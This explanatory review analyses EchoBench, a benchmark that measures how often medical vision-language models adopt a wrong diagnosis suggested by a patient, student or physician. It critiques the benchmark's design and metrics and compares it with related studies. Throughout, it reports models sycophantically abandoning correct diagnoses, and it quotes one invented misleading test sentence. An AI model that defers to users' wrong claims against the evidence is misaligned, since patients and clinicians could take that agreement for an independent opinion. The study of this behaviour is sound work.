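# EchoBench: a benchmark of sycophancy in medical vision-language models

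## What EchoBench tests and how it was built

EchoBench is a benchmark that measures how often AI models that read medical images go along with a wrong diagnosis suggested by the user. It contains 2,122 images, each with a multiple-choice question about the diagnosis, and pairs them with 90 misleading sentences in the voices of patients, medical students and physicians. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues introduced it in a preprint dated 24 September 2025, ran it on 24 models and put the questions online. Eight of the twelve authors work at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and the other four come from Shanghai Jiao Tong, Fudan, Sun Yat-sen and Zhejiang universities in China. No journal or conference appears to have published the paper since.

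EchoBench tests large vision-language models (LVLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text. Some, such as GPT-4o, are general-purpose, while others, such as LLaVA-Med, had further training on medical images. Researchers usually test these models by visual question answering, in which they ask a question about an image and compare the model's reply with a known correct answer. Medical tests of this kind have mostly measured accuracy on neutral questions, but people who consult a doctor or a program often have a diagnosis in mind. A model can score well on neutral questions and still be sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. In a clinic, a patient or physician could suggest a mistaken diagnosis to the model and take its agreement for an independent second opinion.

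An invented question shows the format. The model receives an X-ray of a wrist with one area outlined, and this text:

> What is the most likely diagnosis for the outlined area of this X-ray?
> A: bone cyst
> B: fracture
> C: osteoarthritis
> D: bone infection

Suppose B is right. The misleading version adds only one sentence, between the question and the options: "My neighbour's wrist looked just like this last spring, and it turned out to be a bone cyst." Bone cyst is now the suggested wrong option, and the benchmark mainly measures how often a model picks that option. In both versions, a standing instruction tells the model to act as a medical expert and reply with a single letter, which leaves it no room to express doubt or tell the user that the image suggests a different diagnosis.

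Most earlier research on sycophancy studied text-only models. Yuan and colleagues cite work at Anthropic by Perez and colleagues (2023) for one likely cause, which is that models learn to agree because developers train them on human ratings that often reward agreement. Sharma and colleagues (2024) also traced the problem to human preference data. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested three chatbots on mathematics and medical advice and found sycophantic behaviour in 58.19% of cases.

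Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?*, extended the study of sycophancy to images with a benchmark called MM-SY. It has 150 questions for each of ten everyday tasks, such as counting objects or naming colours. After the model answers, the user asks it to switch to a wrong answer in a suggestive, polite or forceful tone. GPT-4V switched in about 31% of cases under the suggestive tone and 57% under the forceful one, while LLaVA-1.5 switched in roughly 90% or more under all three. EchoBench's main test instead presents the wrong suggestion with the question. It therefore measures how the suggestion affects the model's first answer, so its rates are not directly comparable with MM-SY's.

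Yuan and colleagues describe EchoBench as the first benchmark of sycophancy in medical LVLMs. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025) posted a separate test two days after EchoBench, on 26 September 2025, in *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models*. Their test reuses three older sets of medical image questions (PathVQA, SLAKE and VQA-RAD).

### The images and questions

The EchoBench team took all its images, along with their questions, from *GMAI-MMBench*, a much larger test of medical image reading by Chen, Ye and colleagues (2024). That benchmark draws on 284 datasets and covers 18 clinical tasks, from recognising organs to grading the severity of disease. Chen and colleagues report that they drew the datasets from public sources and hospitals and selected about 26,000 questions from cases that people had checked by hand.

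Chen and colleagues built those questions from datasets that already had labels, such as the name of a disease. They standardised the labels, generated each question's wording from the image type and the task, and filled the list of options by picking at random from a pool of labels. This produces some options that no clinician would consider. One sample question, about a close-up image of skin, offers chest diseases as options. Anyone who can tell skin from lung will reject those, whereas a question that offers two similar bowel conditions may be hard even for a specialist. Because EchoBench reuses questions from this set, a user's wrong suggestion may be close to the truth in one case and absurd in the next.

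Yuan and colleagues kept only the 2,122 disease-diagnosis questions in this source's validation set, the portion that developers use to check a model during development. Each question has one right option and one to four wrong ones. Chen and colleagues put the accuracy of random guessing at about 27% for disease diagnosis in the parent benchmark, which corresponds to just under four options per question. Three-dimensional scans appear as flat colour images, so the model doesn't get the stack of slices that a radiologist would scroll through. It also gets no medical history.

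The images span 18 hospital departments, very unevenly. Ophthalmology and pulmonary medicine have 310 each, sports medicine has 270 and medical oncology 210. Endocrinology has 25, and so does otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat). The spread across the 20 imaging modalities, or types of image, is more lopsided still:

| Modality | Images |
|---|---|
| Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), general category | 580 |
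| Computed tomography (CT) | 358 |
| X-ray | 270 |
| Fundus photography (the back of the eye) | 250 |
| Dermoscopy (magnified skin) | 190 |
| Histopathology (tissue under the microscope) | 147 |
| Endoscopy | 110 |
| Thirteen other modalities together | 217 |

The first four rows make up 69% of the benchmark. The benchmark is also less varied than its 20 modalities suggest, since nine of them are forms of MRI. Eight of those nine are specialised scan types with 52 images in total, and two of the eight have only two images each. A percentage based on so few images is almost no evidence of how models handle that modality in general.

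Chen and colleagues also sorted their questions by perceptual granularity, which is how the relevant part of an image is marked. At the image level, nothing is marked and the question concerns the whole picture. The other three levels mark a region with a box around it, a contour along its edge, or a mask over its exact area. EchoBench keeps all four levels and gives counts by department and modality, but not by level.

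### The nine bias types

The misleading sentences belong to nine bias types, three for each kind of user. Each type is named after the user's error. "Overconfidence bias", for example, refers to an overconfident physician, and EchoBench tests whether the model goes along with that physician's mistake.

A patient with *online information bias* relies on search results, health websites or forums. One with *social reference bias* reasons from the case of a friend, relative or acquaintance who seemed to have the same condition. One with *geographical trust bias* trusts a prestigious hospital elsewhere, whose doctors supposedly favour the wrong diagnosis.

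The physician's three errors concern professional judgement. In *overconfidence bias*, long experience makes the physician certain, and they assert the diagnosis outright. In *recency bias*, the physician names a condition because a run of recent patients with similar scans all had it. In *false consensus bias*, the physician overestimates how far colleagues agree and presents the wrong answer as the team's view.

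Medical students rely on what they have been learning. In *canonical knowledge bias*, the student rigidly applies a textbook or standard reference. In *authority bias*, the student defers to a professor or senior doctor who supposedly taught the wrong diagnosis for such images. In *case anchoring bias*, the student matches the image to a remembered case from a lecture, exam or rotation.

The standing instruction is the same for patients, students and physicians, so only the added sentence tells the model who is speaking. These sentences give the model very little to reason about, because they appeal to a source or a resemblance and never identify a specific visible feature that would support the wrong diagnosis. The overconfident physician sentences usually state a diagnosis for the image itself, while those for recency and case anchoring mostly report what similar images turned out to be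 and leave the conclusion to the model. Comparisons between bias types therefore partly reflect how directly the sentences suggest the wrong diagnosis.

### Writing and filtering the prompts

To write the sentences, Yuan and colleagues looked through real consultation records and diagnostic reports for ways people bring in outside opinions, and asked attending physicians and medical students what sounds realistic. They used this to draft a first set by hand, then gave some of these sentences to a language model as examples to generate more. They tested the candidates on models and kept those that "can effectively induce sycophantic responses", ten for each bias type and 90 in total.

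This last step determines how to read every rate that EchoBench reports. Suppose a team drafts 300 sentences that sway a model on 30% of questions on average, then keeps the 90 most effective, which sway it on 60%. The published rate will be near 60%, twice the average for all the drafts. This selection is reasonable in a stress test, which checks whether a model holds up under pressure that is known to work, but it means the result doesn't estimate how often models mislead people in ordinary use. Another reason is that the EchoBench user is always wrong, while real users are sometimes right and often suggest nothing.

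The filter distorts comparisons between models less, since all 24 were tested with sentences from the same pool. But Yuan and colleagues do not name the models they used in the trial runs. If some of those are among the 24, the selection favoured sentences that work on them in particular, and those models' rates may be too high relative to the rest. They also do not report how many candidate sentences they discarded or how strong an effect a sentence needed to be kept. If the filter was stricter for some bias types than for others, the differences between types will be partly due to the filter.

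The team made one statistical check on the finished sentences. It used an OpenAI model, text-embedding-3-large, to turn each sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity between sentences of different bias types. For two vectors u and v this is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The averages for pairs of bias types ran from 0.30 to 0.43, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the nine types are distinct enough in wording and meaning.

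That is fair, but the reported figures compare only sentences from different types, not the ten sentences within each type, which vary less. All ten for social reference bias, for instance, describe another person with a matching scan or case and the diagnosis that person received. The 90 sentences therefore amount to far fewer than 90 independent ways of misleading a model. The check also doesn't measure realism. The evidence for that is the consultation records and the advice of the physicians and students.

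Yuan and colleagues do not explain how they matched sentences to images, but their results suggest part of the method. For the modalities with only two images, the sycophancy rates are all multiples of one eighteenth (5.56%, 11.11% and so on). Two images would yield eighteen answers if each appeared nine times, once with a sentence of each bias type. If so, a model answers 19,098 misleading questions in a full run, plus the 2,122 neutral ones. How the team chose among the ten sentences of each type for a given image is unclear.

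The more serious omission is that the paper gives no rule for choosing which wrong option the user suggests when a question has several. The choice could have been random or could have favoured plausible errors, and the same option may or may not recur across all nine versions of a question. A plausible error is harder to resist than an implausible one, such as a chest disease suggested for a picture of skin. The model is also more likely to make a plausible error unprompted, in which case its answer matches the user's suggestion even though the user had no influence on it.

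## How answers are scored and how the 24 models did

Yuan and colleagues ran every model at temperature 0, so that it always picked its most probable next word and a repeat run should give nearly the same answers. If a reply wasn't a single letter, they passed it, with the question and options, to a second language model, such as GPT-4o, which returned the closest option, or Z if none fitted. A Z counts as an error but can't match the suggested wrong option, so a model that refuses to answer loses accuracy but looks less sycophantic. The paper does not report how many replies were marked Z.

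The paper also does not state how many questions each model answered. The earlier estimate of nine biased questions per image, or 19,098 per model, is still an inference from the percentages, but the results by hospital department fit it. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's sycophancy rate on the 25 endocrinology images is 39.11%, which is 88 out of 225, or nine questions for each image.

### The three metrics

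For each biased question, let G be the right option and U the wrong option that the user suggests. Let A be the model's answer to the neutral version of the question and B its answer to the biased version. The three metrics are then:

- no-bias accuracy = share of questions where A = G
- sycophancy rate = share of questions where B = U
- answer change rate = share of questions where A ≠ B

All three have the full set of questions as their denominator, including those that the model got wrong before the user suggested anything.

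### Results

Sixteen of the 24 models picked the suggested wrong option on more than 60% of the biased questions. The table gives eight of the 24, from the lowest sycophancy rate to the highest.

| Model | Sycophancy rate (%) | No-bias accuracy (%) | Answer change rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 38.51 | 48.12 | 26.08 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45.98 | 56.69 | 37.24 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55.39 | 43.45 | 42.77 |
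| MedDr (medical-specific) | 58.48 | 52.45 | 58.32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.15 | 66.31 | 50.61 |
| Grok-2-Vision | 89.95 | 54.90 | 74.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.17 | 28.89 | 71.44 |
| LLaVA-Med v1.5 (medical-specific) | 98.75 | 32.75 | 70.71 |

DeepSeek-VL-7B, a small open model, has the lowest sycophancy rate but answers fewer than half of the neutral questions correctly. Accuracy is also a poor predictor of sycophancy among the stronger models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-2-Vision score within two points of each other on neutral questions, but Grok's sycophancy rate is almost twice Claude's. The average sycophancy rate is about 67% for the eight proprietary models, 75% for the twelve general-purpose open models and 83% for the four medical-specific ones.

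Three of the averages in the paper contain errors. The paper gives Qwen-VL-Plus a sycophancy rate of 79.18%, but the model's rates for the nine bias types average 75.95%, and so do its department rates when weighted by the number of images. By the same check, RadFM should have 75.79% instead of 77.15%, and MedDr 57.98% instead of 58.48%. These errors are too small to affect the overall results, and this section uses the published figures.

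All 24 models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published EchoBench results for newer ones. The table therefore shows how models that are now several generations old responded to pressure from sentences the team had selected for their effect.

### What the sycophancy rate mixes together

The sycophancy rate counts an answer that matches the user's wrong suggestion the same way, whatever the model answered without the suggestion. In the invented wrist X-ray question, the right answer is a fracture and the user suggests a bone cyst. A model that answers "bone cyst" may have answered "fracture" without the suggestion, and so switched from right to wrong. It may have answered "osteoarthritis" and switched from one wrong answer to another. Or it may have answered "bone cyst" both times, so the suggestion had no visible effect.

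Even a model that ignores the user completely will therefore have a sycophancy rate above zero. If it spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options, the expected rate is

(1 − accuracy) / (number of options − 1).

With four options, this comes to 11% at GPT-4.1's accuracy, 14% at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 22% at LLaVA-Med's. The least accurate models are therefore at a disadvantage, which is larger if the simulated users tend to suggest tempting wrong answers.

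The answer change rate helps separate cases where a model switched to the suggested option from cases where it had already chosen that option. Every such switch is an answer change, so the switches can account for no more of the sycophancy rate than the answer change rate. The rest must come from questions where the model had already chosen the suggested option. These questions therefore contribute at least the difference between the two rates, which is 28 points for LLaVA-Med and about 9 points each for Claude and GPT-4.1. Yuan and colleagues cite this overlap as the reason answer change rates are generally lower than sycophancy rates.

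The published figures also give a minimum and maximum for reversals, in which a model switches from the correct answer to the wrong one a user suggests. GPT-4.1 picked the suggested wrong option on 59.15% of the biased questions but was wrong on only 33.69% of the neutral ones, so at least 25.46% of all questions must have produced reversals. In general, the minimum is accuracy + sycophancy rate − 100, or zero if that is negative. Reversals can't exceed the smaller of accuracy and the answer change rate, because each one requires both a correct first answer and a changed answer.

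| Model | Reversals, as % of all questions | Reversals, as % of initially correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.67 to 37.24 | 5 to 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.46 to 50.61 | 38 to 76 |
| LLaVA-Med v1.5 | 31.50 to 32.75 | 96 to 100 |

LLaVA-Med reversed nearly all of its correct answers. The published totals are consistent with Claude reversing anywhere from very few of its correct answers to two thirds of them. That range overlaps with GPT-4.1's, so although Claude's sycophancy rate is 13 points lower, the totals don't show that it reverses correct answers less often. The EchoBench team could settle this by counting reversals in the answers it already has.

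Some published descriptions of EchoBench confuse its sycophancy rate with the rate at which models reverse correct answers. In their review *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, Mehda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) write that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed a correct answer on 45.98% of trials and GPT-4.1 on 59.15%. Neither figure can be a reversal rate, because Claude changed its answer on only 37.24% of the questions and GPT-4.1 on 50.61%. The review's abstract also states that medical-specialist models will abandon a correct reading on most trials, but LLaVA-Med, its main example, was initially correct on only about a third of them.

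A model may also change its answer for reasons other than the user's suggestion. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Basu and colleagues (2026) gave two medical models their own earlier reasoning back, unaltered, as additional text. On the questions analysed, LLaVA-Med changed 10.5% of its answers and MedGemma changed 18.0%. EchoBench has no comparable control, such as a harmless extra sentence of the same length, so some of the changes it records may be due to extra text of any kind.

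### Studies that keep the neutral answer in view

EchoBench's headline metric uses only the answers to the biased questions, while other studies include a comparison with the neutral versions in their main result. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five text models to sound warmer and compared them with the originals on general knowledge, conspiracy theories and medicine. They asked each question with and without a mistaken belief added by the user. The warm models' error rate was about 7 percentage points higher than the originals' on the neutral questions and 11 points higher when the user stated a wrong belief. Without the neutral questions, readers might have attributed the whole 11-point gap to sycophancy, although most of it was present even when the user stated no belief.

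*Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a 1.2-million-trial study of text models, defines sycophancy in two ways, depending on when the false claim appears. If the claim comes with the question, a wrong answer that agrees with it counts as sycophantic, much as in EchoBench. If the claim comes after the model's first answer, the study counts only cases where that answer was correct, so every sycophantic response is a change from a correct answer to a wrong one.

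The closest published comparison for models of 2026 is in dentistry. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026) gave five chatbots 200 cases in March 2026, half with an image and half as text only. The cases were in Turkish and asked for a diagnosis without offering options. Each chatbot received three versions of each case, each in a fresh session. One version was neutral, one added that the finding was thought to be associated with a particular wrong diagnosis, and one attributed the same wrong diagnosis to a specialist. Two specialists had checked beforehand that each wrong diagnosis was clinically plausible, a check that the EchoBench paper doesn't describe.

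The milder cue reduced average accuracy from 58.8% to 47.8%, and the specialist's supposed opinion reduced it to 35.5%. The next table shows the results for the specialist version, with separate columns for answers that were right in the neutral version and those that were wrong. The last two columns are statistical estimates that give image and text cases equal weight.

| Model | Accuracy, neutral (%) | Accuracy, specialist cue (%) | Correct answers reversed (%) | Wrong answers aligned with the cue (%) |
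|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 57.5 | 28.5 | 52.1 | 44.1 |
| Gemini 3 | 65.0 | 32.5 | 51.3 | 65.6 |
| Grok 4 | 58.5 | 39.5 | 33.4 | 36.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.5 | 33.0 | 40.9 | 56.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.5 | 44.0 | 28.3 | 48.1 |

This answers a question that can't be answered from EchoBench's totals. One sentence citing a specialist made these models give up 28% to 52% of their correct diagnoses, and the milder sentence made them give up 12% to 28%. The problem therefore persisted in models about a year newer than the newest in EchoBench. The figures are imprecise because Geduk and colleagues asked each version only once, through public websites where they couldn't set the temperature, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between replies.

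### Are medical-specific models worse?

Two of the four medical-specific models have sycophancy rates above 95%, LLaVA-Med v1.5 at 98.75% and Qilin-Med-VL-Chat at 97.71%, though the EchoBench abstract says most do. RadFM's rate of 77.15% is close to that of Qwen-VL-Chat, a general-purpose model, at 76.72%. MedDr has the sixth-lowest rate of all 24 models, slightly below GPT-4.1's. The medical-specific models average 83%, the worst of the three groups, but with only four models and such different rates, this is weak evidence about the effect of medical training itself.

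Yuan and colleagues blame poor-quality medical training data, which they think left these models unable to follow instructions and led to irrelevant and incorrect replies. This may explain the low accuracy, but it explains the sycophancy rate less well, because an irrelevant reply fits none of the options and would lower the rate. To reach 98.75%, LLaVA-Med must have pointed to the suggested option in nearly all its replies. Perhaps it repeated the user's claim in a sentence and the second language model turned that into a letter, but the paper has no breakdown of replies that would confirm this. Mehda and colleagues also acknowledge that the specialist models failed partly because their ability to follow instructions collapsed.

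The paper's main evidence that medical training does harm is that LLaVA-Med v1.5 is less accurate and more sycophantic than the general-purpose LLaVA-1.5-7B. The paper's conclusion calls such pairs medical models and their "base counterparts", but LLaVA-Med v1.5 is probably not a retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B. According to Bhowal and colleagues, it joins an image encoder to the language model Mistral-7B, and Microsoft's *LLaVA-Med-v1.5-Mistral-7B* model card places it under Mistral's licence. The general-purpose LLaVA model with a Mistral base is version 1.6, according to its model card, and EchoBench did not include it. The gap between the two tested models may therefore reflect different language models as well as medical training.

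Later studies have had mixed results. Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, tested four open models on yes/no questions about scans. When a model answered correctly, a scripted user contradicted it for up to ten turns. In half of the conversations, the user also presented a fake prescription as support. MedGemma-4B, the only medical model, gave up 99.6% of its correct answers, compared with 54.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B, the most resistant of the four. MedGemma had initially answered 68% of the questions correctly, within the range of the other models, so poor image reading doesn't explain its result.

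Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, reached the opposite conclusion about medical training. They gave nine models cases in which a patient believed a specific but wrong diagnosis, and the models adopted it 23.2% of the time on average. Medical fine-tuning and larger size both made models less likely to change their diagnosis. Together, these results suggest that the effect of medical training depends on the particular model and how it was trained. EchoBench's four medical models are too few and too different from one another to isolate that effect.

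Another explanation for at least three of them is that they apparently extract little from the images and so have mostly the text to go on. LLaVA-Med gets 32.75% of the neutral questions right, Qilin-Med 29.78% and RadFM 23.81%, all close to the 27% or so expected from random guessing.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the missing images

DeepSeek-V3 may be the clearest example of this. The paper lists it among the open-source LVLMs, with a sycophancy rate of 95.17%. But TechNode's *DeepSeek launches new AI model with 671 billion parameters rivaling GPT-4o* (2024) reported that the model did not accept images when DeepSeek released it in December 2024. DeepSeek announced image input for its API in August 2026, through an experimental version of a later model, V4.

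The model's size also doesn't match the paper's description of the tests. Yuan and colleagues write that they chose open-source versions with roughly 7 billion parameters and ran all tests on graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which would fill 28 such cards even at one byte per parameter. They may have used DeepSeek's online service, or the row may belong to a different model under the wrong name. The reported accuracy of 28.89% is barely above guessing, as one would expect from a model that received only the text.

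If so, the 95.17% doesn't usefully measure sycophancy. Without an image, the user's sentence is the only information about the patient, and a model that must reply with one letter can't report that the image is missing, so following the user is reasonable. A missing image might not be obvious from freer replies either. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about medical images without attaching them, and the models still named diagnoses.

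The row is still useful as an accidental control. It suggests that a model working from text alone has a sycophancy rate of around 95% on EchoBench. LLaVA-Med and Qilin-Med have similar accuracy and sycophancy rates only two to four points higher, so their results could come largely from failing to use the image rather than from any special tendency to please the user. Bhowal and colleagues found support for this link when they replaced the scan with a plain grey picture, and both LLaVA-Med and MedGemma relied more heavily on the text. Running all 24 models on EchoBench without images would show how much of each model's sycophancy rate comes from failing to use the image, but the paper reports no such test.

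The same doubt applies to DeepSeek V3.2's results in the dental study. Geduk and colleagues submitted 100 image cases to the model through its public website in March 2026. According to the website AI Productivity, DeepSeek was still testing image understanding with a limited group of users in April. Each image came with a written scenario, so the model may have answered from the text without reading the images.

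## Whether the speaker, the specialty and the image matter

The overall sycophancy rates combine nine types of misleading sentence, 18 hospital departments and 20 types of image, which Yuan and colleagues also report separately. They conclude that models give in most to authority, in specialties where the models have little knowledge, and on less common types of image. Their tables show large differences between departments and between image types, but only small ones between speakers.

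### The speaker

The paper reports that online sources, the overconfident physician and the student's senior doctor mislead models most, and interprets this as a sign of deference to authority. It gives no averages across models for the nine bias types, so the "all 24 models" column below was calculated from its table.

| Who or what the user relies on | Role | All 24 models (%) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (%) | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-4.1 (%) |
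|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online information | Patient | 76.2 | 40.7 | 60.7 | 63.4 |
| Own long experience (overconfidence) | Physician | 75.3 | 41.6 | 46.4 | 50.3 |
| Professor or senior doctor | Student | 75.2 | 53.6 | 62.7 | 67.1 |
| Prestigious hospital | Patient | 74.7 | 54.9 | 69.0 | 65.7 |
| Textbook | Student | 73.9 | 48.5 | 61.7 | 67.0 |
| Recent patients | Physician | 73.6 | 45.3 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
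| Colleagues' agreement | Physician | 72.5 | 55.3 | 55.5 | 53.2 |
| Remembered case | Student | 71.5 | 36.1 | 52.3 | 54.5 |
| Friends and family | Patient | 68.1 | 37.8 | 51.6 | 48.7 |

The three types named in the paper do rank first, but the prestigious hospital is only half a point behind, and all the types fall within eight points of each other. The three roles are almost level, at 73.0% for patients, 73.8% for physicians and 73.5% for students. The clearest pattern is that friends and family are the weakest cue for 16 of the 24 models, which suggests that a source's credibility has some effect on the models' answers.

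The averages also combine models with opposite patterns. The overconfident physician is the weakest of the nine cues for GPT-4o and the second weakest for GPT-4.1, but the strongest for small open models such as DeepSeek-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. Both GPT models followed physicians less often than patients or students, whereas physicians should have influenced them most if authority drove these results.

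Bhowal and colleagues object that EchoBench changes both the speaker and the content of the sentence. Some sentences also suggest the diagnosis more directly than others, so a difference in results between two bias types may not be due to the speaker.

In their own experiment, the researchers kept the text fixed and varied its label. They asked two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, to explain their answers to questions about radiology images. Another language model then changed one clinical detail in each explanation, such as whether a finding was present, so that the explanation supported a different answer. The researchers gave the medical model the edited text under one of four labels and counted how often its answer changed.

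| Label on the identical text | LLaVA-Med, answers changed (%) | MedGemma, answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Your own earlier finding" | 18.4 | 45.9 |
| "Evidence" | 38.0 | 46.9 |
| Senior radiologist's note | 26.8 | 46.1 |
| Medical student's note | 25.3 | 42.5 |

LLaVA-Med followed the senior radiologist and the student at similar rates, with a gap of 1.5 points that is within sampling error. The plain label "Evidence" influenced it more than either speaker did. MedGemma followed the student 3.6 points less often than the radiologist, a small but statistically clear difference. These results cover only two models, and the edited explanations contain more clinical detail than EchoBench's sentences, so the results don't rule out a larger authority effect in other models or with EchoBench's sentences.

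*Why LLMs Give In* found a clearer difference between speakers in text-only models, also with the false claim held fixed. When the claim came with the question, the odds of a sycophantic answer were 1.83 times as high for a physician as for a layperson, and 1.91 times as high for a medical student. The absolute differences were small, because models gave in to laypeople on only 2.0% of these questions and to physicians on 2.9%. The slightly higher odds for students also don't fit a simple ranking by expertise.

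In tests that challenge a model after it has answered, the effect of the speaker's authority varies by model. In *To Agree or To Be Right?*, Aranya and Desai (2026) told six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that a senior radiologist, a panel of five radiologists or a clinical guideline disagreed with them. LLaVA-Med kept 22% to 37% of its correct answers against the single radiologist, depending on the dataset, but only 3% to 5% against the panel. IDEFICS2 resisted the panel better than the single radiologist on one of the three datasets. Ahmed and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave up 46% of its correct answers to a user who claimed no authority and 91% to one who cited specialists. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a user who cited a neighbour, then a nurse and then a doctor was less persuasive than one who cited nobody.

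### The specialty

Rates differ much more between departments. The table shows the two departments with the lowest rates and the three with the highest. The averages are again calculated from the paper's figures.

| Department | Images | All 24 models (%) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (%) | GPT-4.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgery | 45 | 50 | 20.3 | 27.2 |
| Ear, nose and throat | 25 | 60 | 23.1 | 38.7 |
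| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 55 | 83 | 66.7 | 86.9 |
| Laboratory medicine and pathology | 97 | 83 | 65.1 | 82.0 |
| Haematology | 35 | 90 | 74.3 | 92.7 |

Nine answers about the same image aren't independent. If they all tend to go the same way, GPT-4.1's rate for ear, nose and throat has a margin of error of about ±19 points. That is too wide to rank departments with similar rates, but it can't explain a gap as large as the one between neurosurgery and haematology.

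Yuan and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because a model that knows less about a specialty answers less confidently and follows the user more readily. This is plausible, and models do tend to be less sycophantic in departments where they answer neutral questions more accurately. But that correlation would appear to some extent even if the user had no influence, because a less accurate model is more likely to pick, by chance, the wrong option the user suggests. With four options and evenly spread errors, that happens 10% of the time at 70% accuracy and 23% of the time at 30% accuracy.

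The answer options are another possible cause. An absurd wrong option makes a neutral question easier to answer and a misleading suggestion easier to reject. A department with many such options would have high accuracy and low sycophancy regardless of how much the models knew about the specialty. The number of options also matters, because any wrong answer to a two-option question matches the user's misleading suggestion.

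A small department may also draw most of its images from one or two source datasets, so its rate would reflect those datasets more than the specialty. The choice of questions can also affect the rate a great deal. In *Why LLMs Give In*, when the false claim came with the question, a question one standard deviation more prone to sycophancy than average had 67 times the average odds of a sycophantic answer. A model one standard deviation more prone than average had 3.2 times the average odds. To test the knowledge explanation, researchers would need to compare departments on questions with equally plausible wrong options.

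### Image types and markings

On average, the 24 models went along with the user on 67% of questions in the general MRI category and 71% in CT, compared with 81% in endoscopy and 83% in colposcopy, the magnified examination of the cervix. GPT-4.1 did so on 39% of MRI questions, 53% of CT questions, 88% of endoscopy questions and all colposcopy questions. Colposcopy has only 15 images, which probably also count towards the high rate for obstetrics and gynaecology because they show the cervix.

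The paper suggests that models resist sycophancy better on CT and MRI because public training data contain many of these scans. X-rays don't fit this explanation well, since they are among the most common medical images, yet their average sycophancy rate is 75%, higher than for CT or MRI.

The specialised MRI types fit even less well. FLAIR, a type of MRI scan that suppresses the signal from fluid, has only ten images in EchoBench, but its average rate is 39%. Claude never chose the suggested option on these images, and GPT-4.1 did so 7% of the time. On the four images from gadolinium-enhanced MRI, which uses an injected contrast agent, Claude's rate was 69% and GPT-4.1's was 97%. Familiarity carried over from training on ordinary MRI wouldn't explain why the rates for these rarer forms differ so much from one another.

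DeepSeek-V3's results suggest that the questions are the cause instead. As the previous section explained, this model probably received no images, yet its sycophancy rate was 34% on FLAIR questions and 99% on general MRI questions. Training on brain scans can't explain that gap if the model received no scans, so something in the wording or options of the FLAIR questions must have made the suggestions easier to reject.

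The marking on the image also seems to matter. Sycophancy was highest when a box marked the relevant area, second highest with no marking, and generally lower with contours and masks. Yuan and colleagues reason that coarse markings give the model less detail, so it relies more on the user. But a box gives more information than no marking, so by this logic it should lead to less sycophancy. The questions also differ across the four levels of marking, which may explain the differences in sycophancy. Showing the same image at all four levels would isolate the effect of the marking.

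### When following the user is reasonable

If models do follow users more when they know less, that isn't necessarily a fault. EchoBench counts a model as sycophantic whether it defers because it is unsure or despite knowing the answer. A doctor who can't make out a blurred scan may sensibly give weight to a colleague's opinion, but a doctor who clearly sees a fracture is wrong to deny it just to agree with the colleague.

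A calculation shows when following the user makes sense. In the invented wrist X-ray question, suppose the model gives fracture a probability of 40% and each of the other three options 20%. The user suggests a bone cyst. Suppose that users who name a diagnosis are right 70% of the time, and that their errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, 10% on each. Bayes' rule multiplies the model's own probability for each diagnosis by the chance that the user would say "bone cyst" if that diagnosis were true:

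- fracture: 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04
- bone cyst: 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14
- each of the other two: 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02

Dividing by the total of 0.22 gives bone cyst 64% and fracture 18%, so the model should switch to bone cyst. If it had initially given fracture a probability of 95%, with the rest split evenly, the same calculation would leave fracture at 86%, and it should keep its answer. The users in EchoBench are always wrong, but the models' inputs don't include that information.

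Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) defend a version of this view in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They argue that whether a model should revise its answer depends on the support available at the time, not on whether the new answer turns out to be correct. In their account, taking in new information is generally useful, and sycophancy is a failure in that process where the model gives the user's unsupported claim too much weight.

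Four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic were tested on text-only exam questions that they had already answered correctly. Each question was repeated with a claim that a particular wrong option was right, attributed to the user or another source. The models followed experts and reference works far more often than they followed the user, and they followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. Telling a model that only a private grader, not the user, would see its answer made little difference. This suggests that the models weren't agreeing mainly to win the user's approval.

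The same study shows why a low sycophancy rate can mislead. On a set of questions where half of the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a trustworthy source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% for Opus and 98% for Sonnet. Opus was less sycophantic, but it was also much less likely to accept good information. EchoBench's main test never includes a correct suggestion, so it can't distinguish a model with good judgement from one that resists suggestions whether or not they are correct.

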